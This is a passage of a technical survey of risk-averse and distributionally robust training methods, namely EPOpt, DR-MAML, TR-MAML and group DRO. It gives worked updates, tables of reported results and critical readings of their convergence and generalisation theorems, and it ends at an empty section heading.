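The most direct way to train on hard tasks is to run the policy on a random batch of tasks and learn only from the runs that went badly. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) did this with simulated robots in *EPOpt*. They wanted policies that would still work when moved from a simulator to a system whose physics isn't known exactly. A neural policy trained in a single simulator tends to exploit its quirks and fail when the physics changes slightly.

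Their method, short for Ensemble Policy Optimization, starts from an *ensemble*, a probability distribution over simulators that differ in parameters such as mass and friction. One update works as follows:

1. Draw $N$ simulators from the ensemble.
2. Run the current policy once in each and record the return. The policy does not observe the simulator's parameters.
3. Find the return that only a share $\alpha$ of the runs fall below.
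4. Discard every run above it.
5. Update the policy on the remaining runs with an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm.

An outer loop then tries the policy on the target system and uses the data to revise the ensemble.

### From the worst simulator to the worst tenth

Robust control, the branch of engineering that designs controllers for uncertain systems, traditionally uses the minimax objective, which maximises the return in the worst possible system. EPOpt instead maximises CVaR over simulators. This removes the need to search for the worst simulator, because random draws from the ensemble are enough to estimate the tail average. But unlike the minimax objective, CVaR depends on the ensemble's probabilities, which express only the designer's beliefs about the target.

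Filtering gives the right gradient for this objective, which is not obvious, since the set of tail simulators changes with the policy. But simulators that enter or leave the tail all have about the same return when they cross its edge, so swapping one for another leaves the average unchanged to first order. What remains is the average gradient over the simulators already in the tail. With $\eta(\theta,p)$ for the expected return of policy $\theta$ in a simulator with parameters $p$, and $y_\alpha(\theta)$ for the return at the edge of the tail,

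$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\mathbb{E}_p\big[\nabla_\theta\,\eta(\theta,p)\mid\eta(\theta,p)\le y_\alpha(\theta)\big].$$

The formula ranks simulators by expected return, while step 3 ranks single runs, so the filter also keeps some unlucky runs from easy simulators.

### One update by hand

Suppose $\alpha=0.3$ and ten runs of a hopping robot give the (invented) returns 900, 1,200, 2,700, 3,100, 3,200, 3,200, 3,300, 3,400, 3,500 and 3,500. The filter keeps the three lowest.

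A policy gradient compares each run with a *baseline*, an estimate of the return to expect. It makes the actions in runs above the baseline more likely and those in runs below it less likely. EPOpt fits the baseline to the kept runs only. With a plain average as the baseline, the comparison looks like this:

| Return of the run | Difference from the average of all ten (2,800) | Difference from the average of the kept three (1,600) |
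|---|---|---|
| 900 | −1,900 | −700 |
| 1,200 | −1,600 | −400 |
| 2,700 | −100 | +1,100 |
| The other seven | +300 to +700 | discarded |

In the run that scored 2,700, the robot may have had a heavy torso and stumbled without falling. Ordinary training slightly discourages the actions from that run because lighter robots hopped further, but the filtered update strongly encourages them because the run is the best in the tail.

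The run may also have scored well because its simulator was milder than the other two, and a shared average cannot correct for that difference. A baseline fitted to the filtered runs can also bias the gradient. But training without any baseline was worse in Rajeswaran and colleagues' tests, with performance dropping very quickly once filtering began.

### Why training has to start on the whole batch

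Filtering from the first update made learning unstable when $\alpha$ was small. An untrained hopper falls almost immediately in nearly every run. If it hops a few times in one run out of ten, only that run shows how to hop, and the filter discards it because its return is too high. The remaining runs are examples of falling, so the updates mostly suppress actions without pointing to better ones.

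Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore trained on the whole batch ($\alpha=1$) for the first 100 updates and switched to the desired $\alpha$ for the last 100. By then the policy could hop in most simulators, and the worst runs differed enough for it to learn from them.

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) later named this problem "blindness to success". In the extreme case, all the runs in the tail have the same return, and no small change to the policy improves the tail average, even if a good strategy already appears elsewhere in the batch. The paper's method lowers the tail fraction gradually from 1 to its final value instead of switching at once. Meanwhile, it samples hard conditions more often, so that training still accounts for risk while the tail fraction is large. Like the abrupt switch in EPOpt, the schedule is a heuristic, and the user has to choose its length.

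### What the filter did for a hopping robot

The experiments used two two-dimensional robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, a one-legged hopper with three motors and the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner with six. The simulators varied in torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia. The hopper's torso mass followed a bell curve around 6 with a standard deviation of 1.5, cut off at 3 and 9. Each update used one run of up to 1,000 steps from each of 240 simulators, so $\alpha=0.1$ left 24 runs to train on. The underlying algorithm was TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), which limits how much each update can change the policy.

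In a first test, only the torso mass varied. Policies trained at a mass of 3, 6 or 9 fell over at even slightly different masses, while the EPOpt policy with $\alpha=0.1$ hopped well over the entire range. This comparison does not show what the filter contributes, because an ensemble without a filter might have done as well. The experiment with all four parameters does separate the two. Rajeswaran and colleagues tested the hopper on a grid of parameter values and reported these returns:

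| Training | Mean | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | 25th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator with average parameters | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 646 | 1,323 |
| Ensemble, α = 1 (no filter) | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 1,928 | 3,461 |
| Ensemble, α = 0.5 | 3,122 | 984 | 1,196 | 1,969 | 3,430 |
| Ensemble, α = 0.2 | 3,097 | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,259 | 3,362 |
| Ensemble, α = 0.1 | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,223 | 3,286 |
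| Ensemble, α = 0.05 | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,841 | 2,939 |

Most of the gain in the mean return comes from the ensemble, while the filter raises the lowest returns. A return of about 2,500 means the hopper moved forward for the whole episode without falling. By that standard, the unfiltered policy failed in more than a quarter of the tests, and the filtered policy with $\alpha=0.1$ failed in 5–10%. The filter lowered the mean return by 5%.

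Keeping half the runs gave lower 5th and 10th percentiles than using no filter. Lowering $\alpha$ from $0.1$ to $0.05$ left 12 runs per update. Mean return fell by another 174 points and the 10th percentile also fell, while the 5th percentile rose by 44 points. The table doesn't include the spread across repeated training runs, so the 44-point difference may be noise, though the large jump at the 10th percentile is less likely to be.

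EPOpt reports its half-cheetah results only as heat maps of return against mass and friction. The filtered policy did well over the whole range, but there are no percentiles to compare with the hopper's.

### Targets outside the ensemble

Rajeswaran and colleagues also trained a hopper policy on an ensemble where every torso had a mass of 6 and only the other three parameters varied, then tested it at other masses. The policy worked over a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when mass had varied in training. CVaR offers no protection at masses other than 6, since they had zero probability in the ensemble. A plausible explanation is that changes in friction, damping and inertia require some of the same corrections as a change in mass. The experiment compared this policy with one trained on a single simulator, so the filter may have contributed little to the result.

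If the target lies far from what the designer expected, EPOpt can move the ensemble towards it. The robot performs one episode on the target system, and the algorithm asks how probable the observed movements would have been under many candidate parameter settings $p_i$. Each candidate gets the weight

$$w_i\;\propto\;\frac{P(p_i)}{S(p_i)}\;\prod_{t}\Pr(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,p_i),$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $P$ is the current ensemble and $S$ the distribution from which the algorithm drew the candidates. A new bell curve fitted to the weighted candidates becomes the next ensemble, and the robust training starts again from there. The worst tenth then refers to a narrower set of simulators, so the policy can give up precautions against physics that the data have ruled out.

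In the test, mass and friction varied, and the target lay far outside the likely region. The hopper completed whole episodes after five episodes of target data and moved well after eleven. Training directly on the target with TRPO would have taken more than 20,000 episodes. The method saves only target data, because every round involves further training in simulation.

None of the experiments used a physical robot. The target was itself a MuJoCo simulator, and in the adaptation test some setting of mass and friction reproduced it exactly. No setting would match a real robot exactly, and small modelling errors could then make the ensemble collapse onto a wrong setting, because the formula multiplies probabilities across steps. If one candidate makes each observed step 1% more probable than another does, it ends up with about 21,000 times the weight after 1,000 steps. Rajeswaran and colleagues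 also note that more parameters require more candidates, and that the revision works poorly if the initial ensemble gave the true setting a very low probability.

### DR-MAML: the same filter in meta-learning

Nothing in the filter is specific to robots. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple Yet Effective Strategy to Robustify the Meta Learning Paradigm*, applied it to MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which trains a network's initial parameters so that a gradient step on a few examples adapts it to a new task. The loss that counts is the one after this step. With $D^C_\tau$ for the few examples and $D^T_\tau$ for the data that test the adapted network, their method, DR-MAML, minimises

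$$\min_{\theta,\,\xi}\;\xi+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[\max\big(\ell(D^T_\tau;\,\theta-\lambda\nabla\ell(D^C_\tau;\theta))-\xi,\;0\big)\Big].$$

This is the threshold form of CVaR with the adapted parameters inside the loss. Each update has two stages. The algorithm adapts the network to every task in the batch, measures the losses and sets the threshold $\xi$ so that a share $\alpha$ lies above it. It then updates the initial parameters on those tasks alone. (Wang and colleagues use $\alpha$ for the complement of the tail, so their 0.7 is 0.3 here.)

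Their main regression problem is to recover a sine wave from 5 or 10 points. The training tasks included many low-amplitude waves and a few high-amplitude ones, whereas the 490 test tasks covered the whole range. With 5 points, $\alpha=0.3$ kept 15 tasks from a batch of 50. The image problems used $\alpha=0.5$, with batches of 16 tasks for Omniglot (handwritten characters) and 4 for mini-ImageNet (photographs). The classifier learned from one example of each of 5 or 20 classes. The table compares DR-MAML with plain MAML. The sine figures, from Wang and colleagues, are squared errors, and the image figures are percentage accuracies.

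| Test | Average: MAML | DR-MAML | Tail: MAML | DR-MAML | Worst: MAML | DR-MAML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine, 5 points (lower is better) | 1.02 | 0.89 | 2.25 | 1.76 | 3.89 | 2.91 |
| Sine, 10 points (lower is better) | 0.66 | 0.54 | 1.15 | 0.96 | 2.57 | 1.70 |
| Omniglot, 20 classes, new alphabets | 67.6 | 74.6 | 60.4 | 66.4 | 49.7 | 51.0 |
| Omniglot, 5 classes, training alphabets | 98.4 | 97.1 | 96.9 | 95.1 | 82.4 | 84.0 |
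| mini-ImageNet, new classes | 46.6 | 49.4 | 44.6 | 47.5 | 44.7 | 47.1 |

In four of these five rows, DR-MAML improves the tail and the average together. For the sine waves this is less surprising than it looks. High amplitudes were rare in training and common in testing, so a method that concentrates on them also does better on average, as Wang and colleagues themselves suggest. Adding more such waves to the training set might have had a similar effect. On the Omniglot training alphabets, where no such shift is at work, DR-MAML lost 1.3 points of average accuracy and did worse in the tail that it was supposed to improve. (The MAML figures for mini-ImageNet cannot all describe the same evaluation, because an average over the worst half of the tasks cannot be lower than the worst task.)

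Wang and colleagues also tried a softer rule that keeps all the tasks but gives exponentially larger weights to those with higher losses. The hard filter's tail error was slightly lower on the 5-point waves (1.76 versus 1.83) and clearly lower with 10 points (0.96 versus 1.13).

On mini-ImageNet, every measure got markedly worse when $\alpha$ went below 0.5. This is consistent with the small batches, since $\alpha=0.25$ would leave only one task out of four to train on. For the sine waves, increasing the batch size improved results up to a point, then made them worse. Wang and colleagues attribute this to simple gradient methods learning less efficiently with very large batches.

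They also tested a policy for a simulated point robot that has to reach an unknown goal. With $\alpha=0.5$, the average step-wise reward improved from −16.6 to −15.3 and the tail from −24.2 to −21.6, while the worst case hardly changed. *Theoretical Investigations and Practical Enhancements on Tail Task Risk Minimization* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with 80 goals and found a much smaller tail gain, from −29.2 to −28.9, with a spread of more than 1 across four runs. The evidence that DR-MAML helps policies is therefore considerably weaker than the evidence from supervised learning.

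### What is proven about the two stages

Wang and colleagues give a theorem that the procedure reaches at least a local optimum if the threshold estimated from the batch is close enough to the true one. Their proof derives the limit on the estimation error as a necessary condition, but the theorem treats it as sufficient. The proof needs a stricter limit, which shrinks with the square of the average tail gradient and therefore approaches zero near an optimum. The proof also assumes that losses vary continuously, which Wang and colleagues concede is not true of classification accuracies.

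Lv and colleagues describe the two stages as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower responds. The leader chooses the distribution of tasks that gives the highest loss, and the follower chooses network parameters that lower it. They prove that an equilibrium exists if losses are bounded and change smoothly, but add that finding one is NP-hard, so in practice one can hope only for a local equilibrium.

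Such an equilibrium need not contain a robust policy, because the adversary moves first in this game. In CVaR training, the policy must come first and then withstand whatever distribution the adversary chooses. An example with two tasks and three possible policies shows the difference. Policy A has loss 0 on task 1 and 1 on task 2, policy B has the reverse, and policy C has 0.6 on both. If the adversary moves first, its best choice is equal weights, and the best reply is A or B, with an average loss of 0.5. But A and B each have a loss of 1 on one task, so the minimax choice is C, whose worst loss is 0.6. Alternating best replies would switch between A and B forever without trying C. The order would make no difference if the losses were convex, but neural network losses are not.

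Lv and colleagues' convergence result assumes that training does approach an equilibrium and gives the speed. Close to it, each update multiplies the remaining distance by at most about

$$\rho=\lVert I-\lambda H\rVert+\lambda\,\beta_q\beta_h,$$

where $\lambda$ is the learning rate and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The constant $\beta_h$ limits how fast the chosen tail changes with the parameters, and $\beta_q$ how much that change affects the gradient. With $\lambda=0.1$, a curvature of 1 in every direction and $\beta_q\beta_h=0.5$, the factor is 0.95, and the distance halves in about 14 updates. With a fixed set of tasks it would be 0.9, which takes about 7. The moving tail thus slows training down, and if it moves too fast for the curvature, $\rho$ exceeds 1 and the theorem says nothing. This is likely for large networks, which usually have directions in which the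 loss is almost flat.

They also bound the tail loss on unseen tasks by the loss on the training batch plus several error terms. One of these, $\mathcal{L}_{\max}(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, where $\mathcal{L}_{\max}$ is the largest possible loss, does not shrink as the batch grows. It is at least $\mathcal{L}_{\max}$ whenever $\alpha$ is 0.5 or less, as in all their experiments, which use 0.5 or 0.3. For these values, the bound guarantees only that the tail loss is no larger than $\mathcal{L}_{\max}$.

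The same paper proposes estimating the threshold more accurately. DR-MAML+ replaces each loss with a small bell curve, adds the curves up and takes the threshold from the smoothed distribution, instead of counting down the ranked losses. On new mini-ImageNet classes, this raised accuracy on the worst half of tasks from 47.5% to 48.1%. Lv and colleagues attribute the modest gain to the small batches.

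Filtering in DR-MAML also takes more time and memory, which the accuracy tables don't show. Lv and colleagues gave all methods the same number of updates, but at $\alpha=0.5$ the filter needs twice as many tasks for each update. A comparison with equal resources would let plain MAML train on the larger batch too. The hopper experiments were stricter about this, because they used the same 240 runs per update for every value of $\alpha$.

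## TR-MAML: replacing the worst task by weights over a finite list

EPOpt and DR-MAML rank the tasks in each batch but keep no record from one batch to the next of which tasks were hard. If the tasks come from a fixed list, training can instead carry a weight for each task across batches and raise it when that task's loss is high. Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020) built TR-MAML on this idea in *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*.

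The model in TR-MAML learns as in MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. With initial parameters $\theta$, the loss on task $i$ after the gradient step, measured on fresh data, is

$$F_i(\theta)=\ell_i^{\text{test}}\big(\theta-\lambda\,\nabla\ell_i^{\text{train}}(\theta)\big).$$

MAML minimises the average of $F_i$ over tasks. Suppose the model is a single number $\theta$ and the loss is its squared distance from a target, which is 0 for 95 tasks and 1 for the other five. With $\lambda=1/4$, the gradient step halves the distance, so $F_i$ is a quarter of the original squared distance. The best average is at $\theta=0.05$, where the five rare tasks have a loss of 0.23 and the others almost none. TR-MAML minimises the largest loss instead,

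$$\min_\theta\;\max_{i\in\{1,\dots,n\}}F_i(\theta),$$

which leads to $\theta=0.5$ and a loss of 0.0625 on every task. This cuts the worst loss by almost three quarters, but raises the average from 0.012 to 0.0625.

The list has to be short, so Collins and colleagues define a task as a group of similar learning problems, and $F_i$ as the average loss over the group. In Omniglot, for example, they count about 2 × 10¹³ ways to choose five of the 1,200 training characters. Grouping the problems by alphabet leaves 25 tasks. The method then protects the alphabet with the worst average loss, but a single hard set of characters in an otherwise easy alphabet has little effect on that alphabet's average.

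### From one task to a set of weights

Let $q_1,\dots,q_n$ be weights that are not negative and add up to 1. The set of all such weights is the *probability simplex* $\Delta_n$. A weighted average is largest when all the weight is on the worst task, so DRO over the whole simplex is the minimax objective:

$$\min_\theta\max_iF_i(\theta)=\min_\theta\max_{q\in\Delta_n}\sum_{i=1}^n q_iF_i(\theta).$$

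The two inner maxima are equal at every $\theta$, so the same $\theta$ is best for both. This relaxation gives the adversary more choices without changing the objective, whereas EPOpt replaced the worst case with a tail average. Weights can change gradually, so training can settle between two tied worst tasks instead of switching back and forth.

### One update

TR-MAML starts with equal weights of $1/n$ and repeats these steps:

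1. Draw a batch of $B$ tasks uniformly from the list, and one learning problem from each.
2. Adapt the model to each problem with a gradient step and measure the loss $F_i$ on the problem's test data.
3. Move $\theta$ a small step against the gradient $\frac{n}{B}\sum q_i\nabla F_i$, summed over the batch.
4. Add $\gamma\,\frac{n}{B}F_i$ to the weight of each task in the batch, where $\gamma$ is a step size.
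5. Replace the weights with the nearest point on the simplex.

This is *projected gradient descent-ascent*. The model takes a descent step on the weighted loss, and the weights take an ascent step that uses $F_i$, the derivative of that loss with respect to $q_i$. The factor $n/B$ makes up for the tasks missing from the batch. The projection in step 5 subtracts the same number from every weight and sets any negative results to zero. The number is chosen so that the remaining weights add up to 1.

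Suppose three tasks have weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and losses 0.1, 0.4 and 1.0, and let $\gamma=0.2$. If all three are in the batch, step 4 gives weights of 0.52, 0.38 and 0.40, which add up to 1.30. Subtracting 0.10 from each gives 0.42, 0.28 and 0.30. Each weight has changed by $\gamma$ times its task's loss minus the average loss of 0.5, that is, by $\gamma(\text{loss}-0.5)$.

With only one task in the batch, the result depends on which one it is:

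| Tasks in the batch | Weight of task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Task 1 only | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Task 2 only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Task 3 only | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The last three rows average to the first, so the small-batch update is right on average. But a single update can move a weight in the wrong direction. For example, task 1 is the easiest, yet its weight rises when it is the only task drawn.

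If a weight would fall below zero, the projection needs a second pass. Starting from 0.05, 0.45 and 0.50, the same losses with a full batch give 0.07, 0.53 and 0.70. Subtracting 0.10 would leave task 1 at −0.03, so it gets zero, and subtracting 0.115 from the other two gives 0.415 and 0.585. Task 1 now has no influence on the model, but its weight can grow again when it next appears in a batch. (Group DRO multiplies weights by an exponential factor instead, which keeps them above zero.)

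In practice $\gamma$ is much smaller. Collins and colleagues used 0.0001 in one experiment with 100 tasks. At that rate, a task whose loss stays 1 above the average takes about 100 updates to double its initial weight. One noisy measurement therefore barely changes the weights, but they also adjust slowly when the model starts doing badly on different tasks.

TR-MAML took about as long to run as MAML in these experiments, because the projection takes much less computation than the gradients. But uniform sampling fills much of the batch with tasks whose weights have fallen to zero. If five of 100 tasks hold all the weight, a batch of 25 contains on average only 1.25 of them.

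### How training time grows with the list

For convex $F_i$, Collins and colleagues bound the *duality gap* after $T$ updates. They average the models and the weights over the whole run. The gap is the averaged model's largest loss minus the lowest weighted loss that any model could reach under the averaged weights. It limits how far the model's worst loss can be from the best possible one. In expectation,

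$$\text{gap}\;\le\;\frac{3\sqrt{n}\,R\,(1+\lambda H)L+3G}{\sqrt{T}},\qquad G^2=\frac{n\,(n+B-1)}{B}\,\ell_{\max}^2,$$

where $R$ is the radius of the allowed parameter region, $L$ limits the slope of the losses, $H$ limits their downward curvature and $\ell_{\max}$ is the largest possible loss. (The expression for $G$ is from the proof, since the main text has $n+B+1$ in place of $n+B-1$.)

A gap of at most $\varepsilon$ thus requires a number of updates proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, which is the best possible rate for such problems. To see how $n$ enters, keep the batch size fixed and much smaller than $n$. Then $G\approx n\,\ell_{\max}/\sqrt{B}$, which eventually outgrows the other term, since that grows only with $\sqrt n$. Solving for $T$ gives

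$$T\;\approx\;\frac{9\,\ell_{\max}^2}{B\,\varepsilon^2}\,n^2.$$

For losses between 0 and 1, a batch of 25 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the term with $G$ alone requires about 450,000 updates for 100 tasks and 37 million for 1,000. The number is so large because each task on a long list is rarely sampled, and when it is, its weight jumps by an amount proportional to $n/B$, as the table of weights shows. Larger batches reduce the number of updates but not the total work. With $B=n$, the bound on $T$ grows only with $n$, but each update processes $n$ tasks. These figures are upper bounds, so actual training may need far fewer updates.

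Neural networks are not convex, so the bound above does not apply to them. (Even a convex loss can lose its convexity through the adaptation step. Collins and colleagues give the example of $1/\theta$ for positive $\theta$.) Their nonconvex result promises less. It concerns a pair $(\theta,q)$ where the gradient of the weighted loss with respect to $\theta$ has length at most $\varepsilon$ and no other weights would raise the loss by more than $\delta$. TR-MAML reaches such a pair, in expectation, after a number of gradient evaluations of order

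$$\max\{1/\varepsilon^5,\;1/\delta^5\}.$$

Ten times the accuracy therefore takes 100,000 times the work. With the step sizes that give this rate and a fixed small batch, the part of the bound for the weights also grows with the fifth power of $n$. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2020), one reviewer called the rates "far from practical".

Because the condition on the weights is stated in expectation, it can also hold when every model in the run fails a task. Here the algorithm returns the model from a randomly chosen update, and the theorem compares the algorithm's weights with the best fixed weights for the whole run. Suppose training spends half its time on a model that fails task 1 and half on a model that fails task 2, with equal weights throughout. Each task then has the same average loss over the run, so no fixed weights would raise the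 expected loss, and the condition holds. The convex result avoids this problem because it averages the models themselves.

The theorem also assumes smooth losses, but the network in the sine-wave experiment used ReLU units, whose outputs have kinks. The evidence for TR-MAML on neural networks is therefore mainly experimental.

### Sine waves, alphabets and photographs

Wang and colleagues later tested DR-MAML on the same sine-wave problem. Each of its 490 tasks is a narrow band of amplitudes, and training used the 95 lowest bands and the five highest. The Omniglot experiments trained on 25 alphabets and tested on 20 new ones, and all the characters in a problem came from the same alphabet. For mini-ImageNet, Collins and colleagues randomly divided the 64 training classes into eight tasks and the 36 test classes into four. Both image problems in the table give the model one example of each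 class, and mini-ImageNet uses five classes per problem. The sine results are squared errors, and the others are percentage accuracies.

| Test | Average: MAML | TR-MAML | Worst task: MAML | TR-MAML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine, 5 points (lower is better) | 1.02 | 1.09 | 3.89 | 2.82 |
| Sine, 10 points (lower is better) | 0.66 | 0.77 | 2.57 | 1.68 |
| Omniglot, 5 classes, training alphabets | 98.4 | 97.4 | 82.4 | 95.0 |
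| Omniglot, 5 classes, new alphabets | 93.5 | 93.1 | 82.5 | 85.3 |
| Omniglot, 20 classes, training alphabets | 99.2 | 92.2 | 33.9 | 82.4 |
| Omniglot, 20 classes, new alphabets | 67.6 | 74.3 | 49.7 | 58.4 |
| mini-ImageNet, training classes | 70.1 | 63.2 | 48.0 | 60.7 |
| mini-ImageNet, new classes | 46.6 | 48.5 | 44.7 | 45.9 |

TR-MAML improves the worst task in every row. On the sine waves, it reduces the worst error by 28% with 5 points and 35% with 10, and roughly halves the spread between tasks, but the average error rises slightly. This comparison is the cleanest because both methods drew amplitudes the same way and differed only in the weights, though the confidence intervals for the worst errors overlap slightly.

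The Omniglot gains are larger but harder to interpret. MAML chose alphabets in proportion to the number of problems that can be made from them, while TR-MAML chose them uniformly. An alphabet of 40 characters contains 42 times as many sets of five as an alphabet of 20. For sets of 20 characters, the ratio is about 138 billion to one, so MAML would almost never train on the smaller alphabet. This probably explains much of MAML's low accuracy, 33.9%, on the worst training alphabet. The table's averages for training alphabets also give more weight to large alphabets. When every alphabet counts equally, MAML's 20-class average falls from 99.2% to 76.5%, and TR-MAML's is 90.0%.

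Uniform sampling without an adversary might have produced much of this improvement. A second NeurIPS reviewer asked for a comparison with a method that minimises the plain average over tasks. That comparison would have settled the question, but the published paper does not include it.

TR-MAML had higher averages than MAML on new alphabets with 20 classes and on new photographs, which surprised the reviewers because MAML optimises the average. Collins and colleagues suggest that MAML overfits to the most frequent training tasks. This fits the 20-class result, where the sampling was most uneven. But with ten classes and one example per class, TR-MAML's average on new alphabets was lower than MAML's (83.6% versus 85.9%).

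*A Simple Yet Effective Strategy to Robustify the Meta Learning Paradigm* used the same benchmarks, so its tail-training method, DR-MAML, can be roughly compared with TR-MAML. On the sine waves, DR-MAML's worst errors were within 0.1 of TR-MAML's, and its average errors were clearly lower. On new alphabets with 20 classes, the average accuracies were almost equal, but TR-MAML reached 58.4% on the worst alphabet and DR-MAML 51.0%.

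### Mixtures of the training tasks

Collins and colleagues also bound the loss on a new task, provided that it is a mixture of the training tasks. A mixture draws each problem from training task $i$ with some probability $a_i$. Its expected loss is therefore the average of the training tasks' expected losses with weights $a_i$, which cannot exceed the largest of them. The rest of the bound accounts for having only $m_i$ sample problems from task $i$. For the best solution $\theta^*$ of the training problem, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

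$$F_{\text{new}}(\theta^*)\;\le\;\min_\theta\max_iF_i(\theta)+\sum_{i=1}^n a_i\left(2\mathfrak{R}_i+\ell_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\log(n/\delta)}{2m_i}}\right).$$

Here $F_i$ is the loss on the sample, and $\mathfrak{R}_i$ is the *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well the available models can fit pure noise on $m_i$ problems. Collins and colleagues do not calculate it for any network.

The guarantee is weakest for tasks with little data. With 100 tasks and $\delta=0.05$, the square-root term is 0.14 for a task with 200 sample problems and 0.44 for one with 20. A simulator can generate more problems for a rare task, which is not possible with a fixed dataset. *Agnostic Federated Learning* (2019) had already trained against unknown mixtures, using data spread over many clients, such as users' devices. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) points out that the earlier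 paper's bound depends on the client with the fewest samples and is loose when clients have only a few hundred each.

The bound covers mixtures of the training tasks, but not tasks that lie between them. If a robot trains on dry and wet floors, a site that is wet on 30% of days is a mixture, so the bound covers it. A damp floor with intermediate friction is a different environment, and the policy may fail there even if the robot walks well on both training floors. The proof averages losses over the listed tasks, and the loss on the damp floor is not such an average.

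For the same reason, the theorem does not explain most of the improvements on new tasks. A sine wave of amplitude 3 is not a mixture of waves with amplitudes 0.5 and 5, so the bound does not cover the 390 amplitude bands missing from training. It also does not cover new alphabets or new classes of photographs.

### Tasks that are too hard, and policies

In the example with three tasks, suppose the loss on task 3 cannot fall below 1.0, perhaps because its labels are partly random. As long as the other losses stay lower, its weight grows until it reaches 1. The model then learns nothing from tasks 1 and 2, and their losses could rise to 1.0 without making the objective worse. A NeurIPS reviewer therefore called the objective brittle rather than robust and said that ordinary differences in difficulty are enough to cause problems. NeurIPS's summary of the reviews lists this among three unresolved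 concerns, and Lv and colleagues also consider the focus on the worst case somewhat extreme.

Collins and colleagues concede that average performance may suffer if some tasks are very different from the rest, and that the method does not protect against deliberately harmful tasks. They suggest optimising the worst case over only the share of tasks known to be harmless, but leave this to future work.

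None of the TR-MAML experiments trains a policy by reinforcement learning. In the version of MAML that Finn and colleagues had already described for policies, the current policy runs a few episodes on a task, a policy-gradient step adapts it, and the adapted policy runs new episodes to measure the loss. TR-MAML's weights would fit into this procedure, but continuous ranges of parameters such as friction and mass would first have to be replaced by a finite list of tasks (RoML works with continuous ranges directly). Ten values for each of three parameters give 1,000 tasks, ten times as many as in the sine-wave experiment.

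The scale of the rewards would also matter. Adding the same constant to every loss does not change an update on the full list, because the projection subtracts it, but the constant does not cancel in a small batch. If the loss is the negative return and a robot's return is around 3,000 on every task, the tasks in the batch lose weight and the tasks left out gain it, whether or not they are hard. Measuring the shortfall from a high reference return would make the losses positive, but a reference far above what the policy can reach would bring back the noise in the other direction, with the tasks in the batch gaining weight whether or not they are hard.

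## Group DRO: protecting the worst group, and why regularisation matters

TR-MAML needs a short list of tasks, so it treats a whole alphabet as one task. Group DRO applies similar grouping to ordinary supervised learning. The designer divides the training data into a handful of groups, usually fewer than the tasks in TR-MAML, and training minimises the highest average loss among them. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced a stable algorithm for group DRO in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They also found that the method does little for a large neural network unless something stops the network from fitting its training data perfectly.

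Experiments on three problems tested whether group DRO produces classifiers that do not rely on shortcuts. Each combination of correct answer and shortcut feature forms a group, which gives four groups for each of the two image problems and six for the language problem. Waterbirds consists of photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, with 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. A network that only recognises the background gets most photographs right but fails on waterbirds on land, which make up 56 of the 4,795 training photographs. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the network has to tell blond hair from dark, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men. In MultiNLI, the network decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction in this dataset, so the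 smallest group contains sentences that follow despite a negation.

### Mixtures of a few groups

The ambiguity set contains every mixture of the $m$ groups. As with the weights in TR-MAML, the worst mixture consists of a single group, so the objective is the highest average loss of any group. The adversary can change how common each group is, but not the distribution of examples within it. Under CVaR over single examples, by contrast, the adversary can pick out any examples with high losses, including mislabelled ones. With group DRO, one mislabelled example among the 56 waterbirds on land has a weight of only 1/56 in that group's average. A group with 1% of the data counts as much in the objective as one with 70%. The drawback is that every training example needs a group label, though the network doesn't need one at test time.

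### The exponentiated weight update

Group DRO keeps a weight for each group and repeats three steps:

1. Draw a group at random, with equal probabilities, and an example from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by $e^{\gamma\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the example's loss and $\gamma$ a step size. Then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Take a gradient step on the example, scaled by its group's weight.

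If the losses $L_g$ of all groups are available at once, the weight update is

$$q_g\;\leftarrow\;\frac{q_g\,e^{\gamma L_g}}{\sum_{h}q_h\,e^{\gamma L_h}}.$$

Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.2 and 1.0, and let $\gamma=0.5$. The factors are $e^{0.1}\approx1.11$ and $e^{0.5}\approx1.65$, so the new normalised weights are 0.40 and 0.60. Only the difference between the losses matters, and here each update multiplies the ratio of the second weight to the first by $e^{0.4}\approx1.49$. If the losses stay the same, the weights are 0.12 and 0.88 after five updates and 0.02 and 0.98 after ten.

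By then the network is training almost entirely on group 2. Suppose this lowers the loss on group 2 to 0.3 but raises the loss on group 1 to 0.7. The ratio of the weights shrinks by a factor of only $e^{0.2}\approx1.22$ per update, so the weights take 20 updates to become equal again. A larger $\gamma$ would shorten this delay but make the weights more sensitive to noise. Since the weights never reach zero, no group drops out of training completely.

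An earlier algorithm for group DRO picked the group with the highest average loss at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. The gradual update avoids jumping between groups and adds less than 5% to the running time.

### When no worst-group loss is left to reduce

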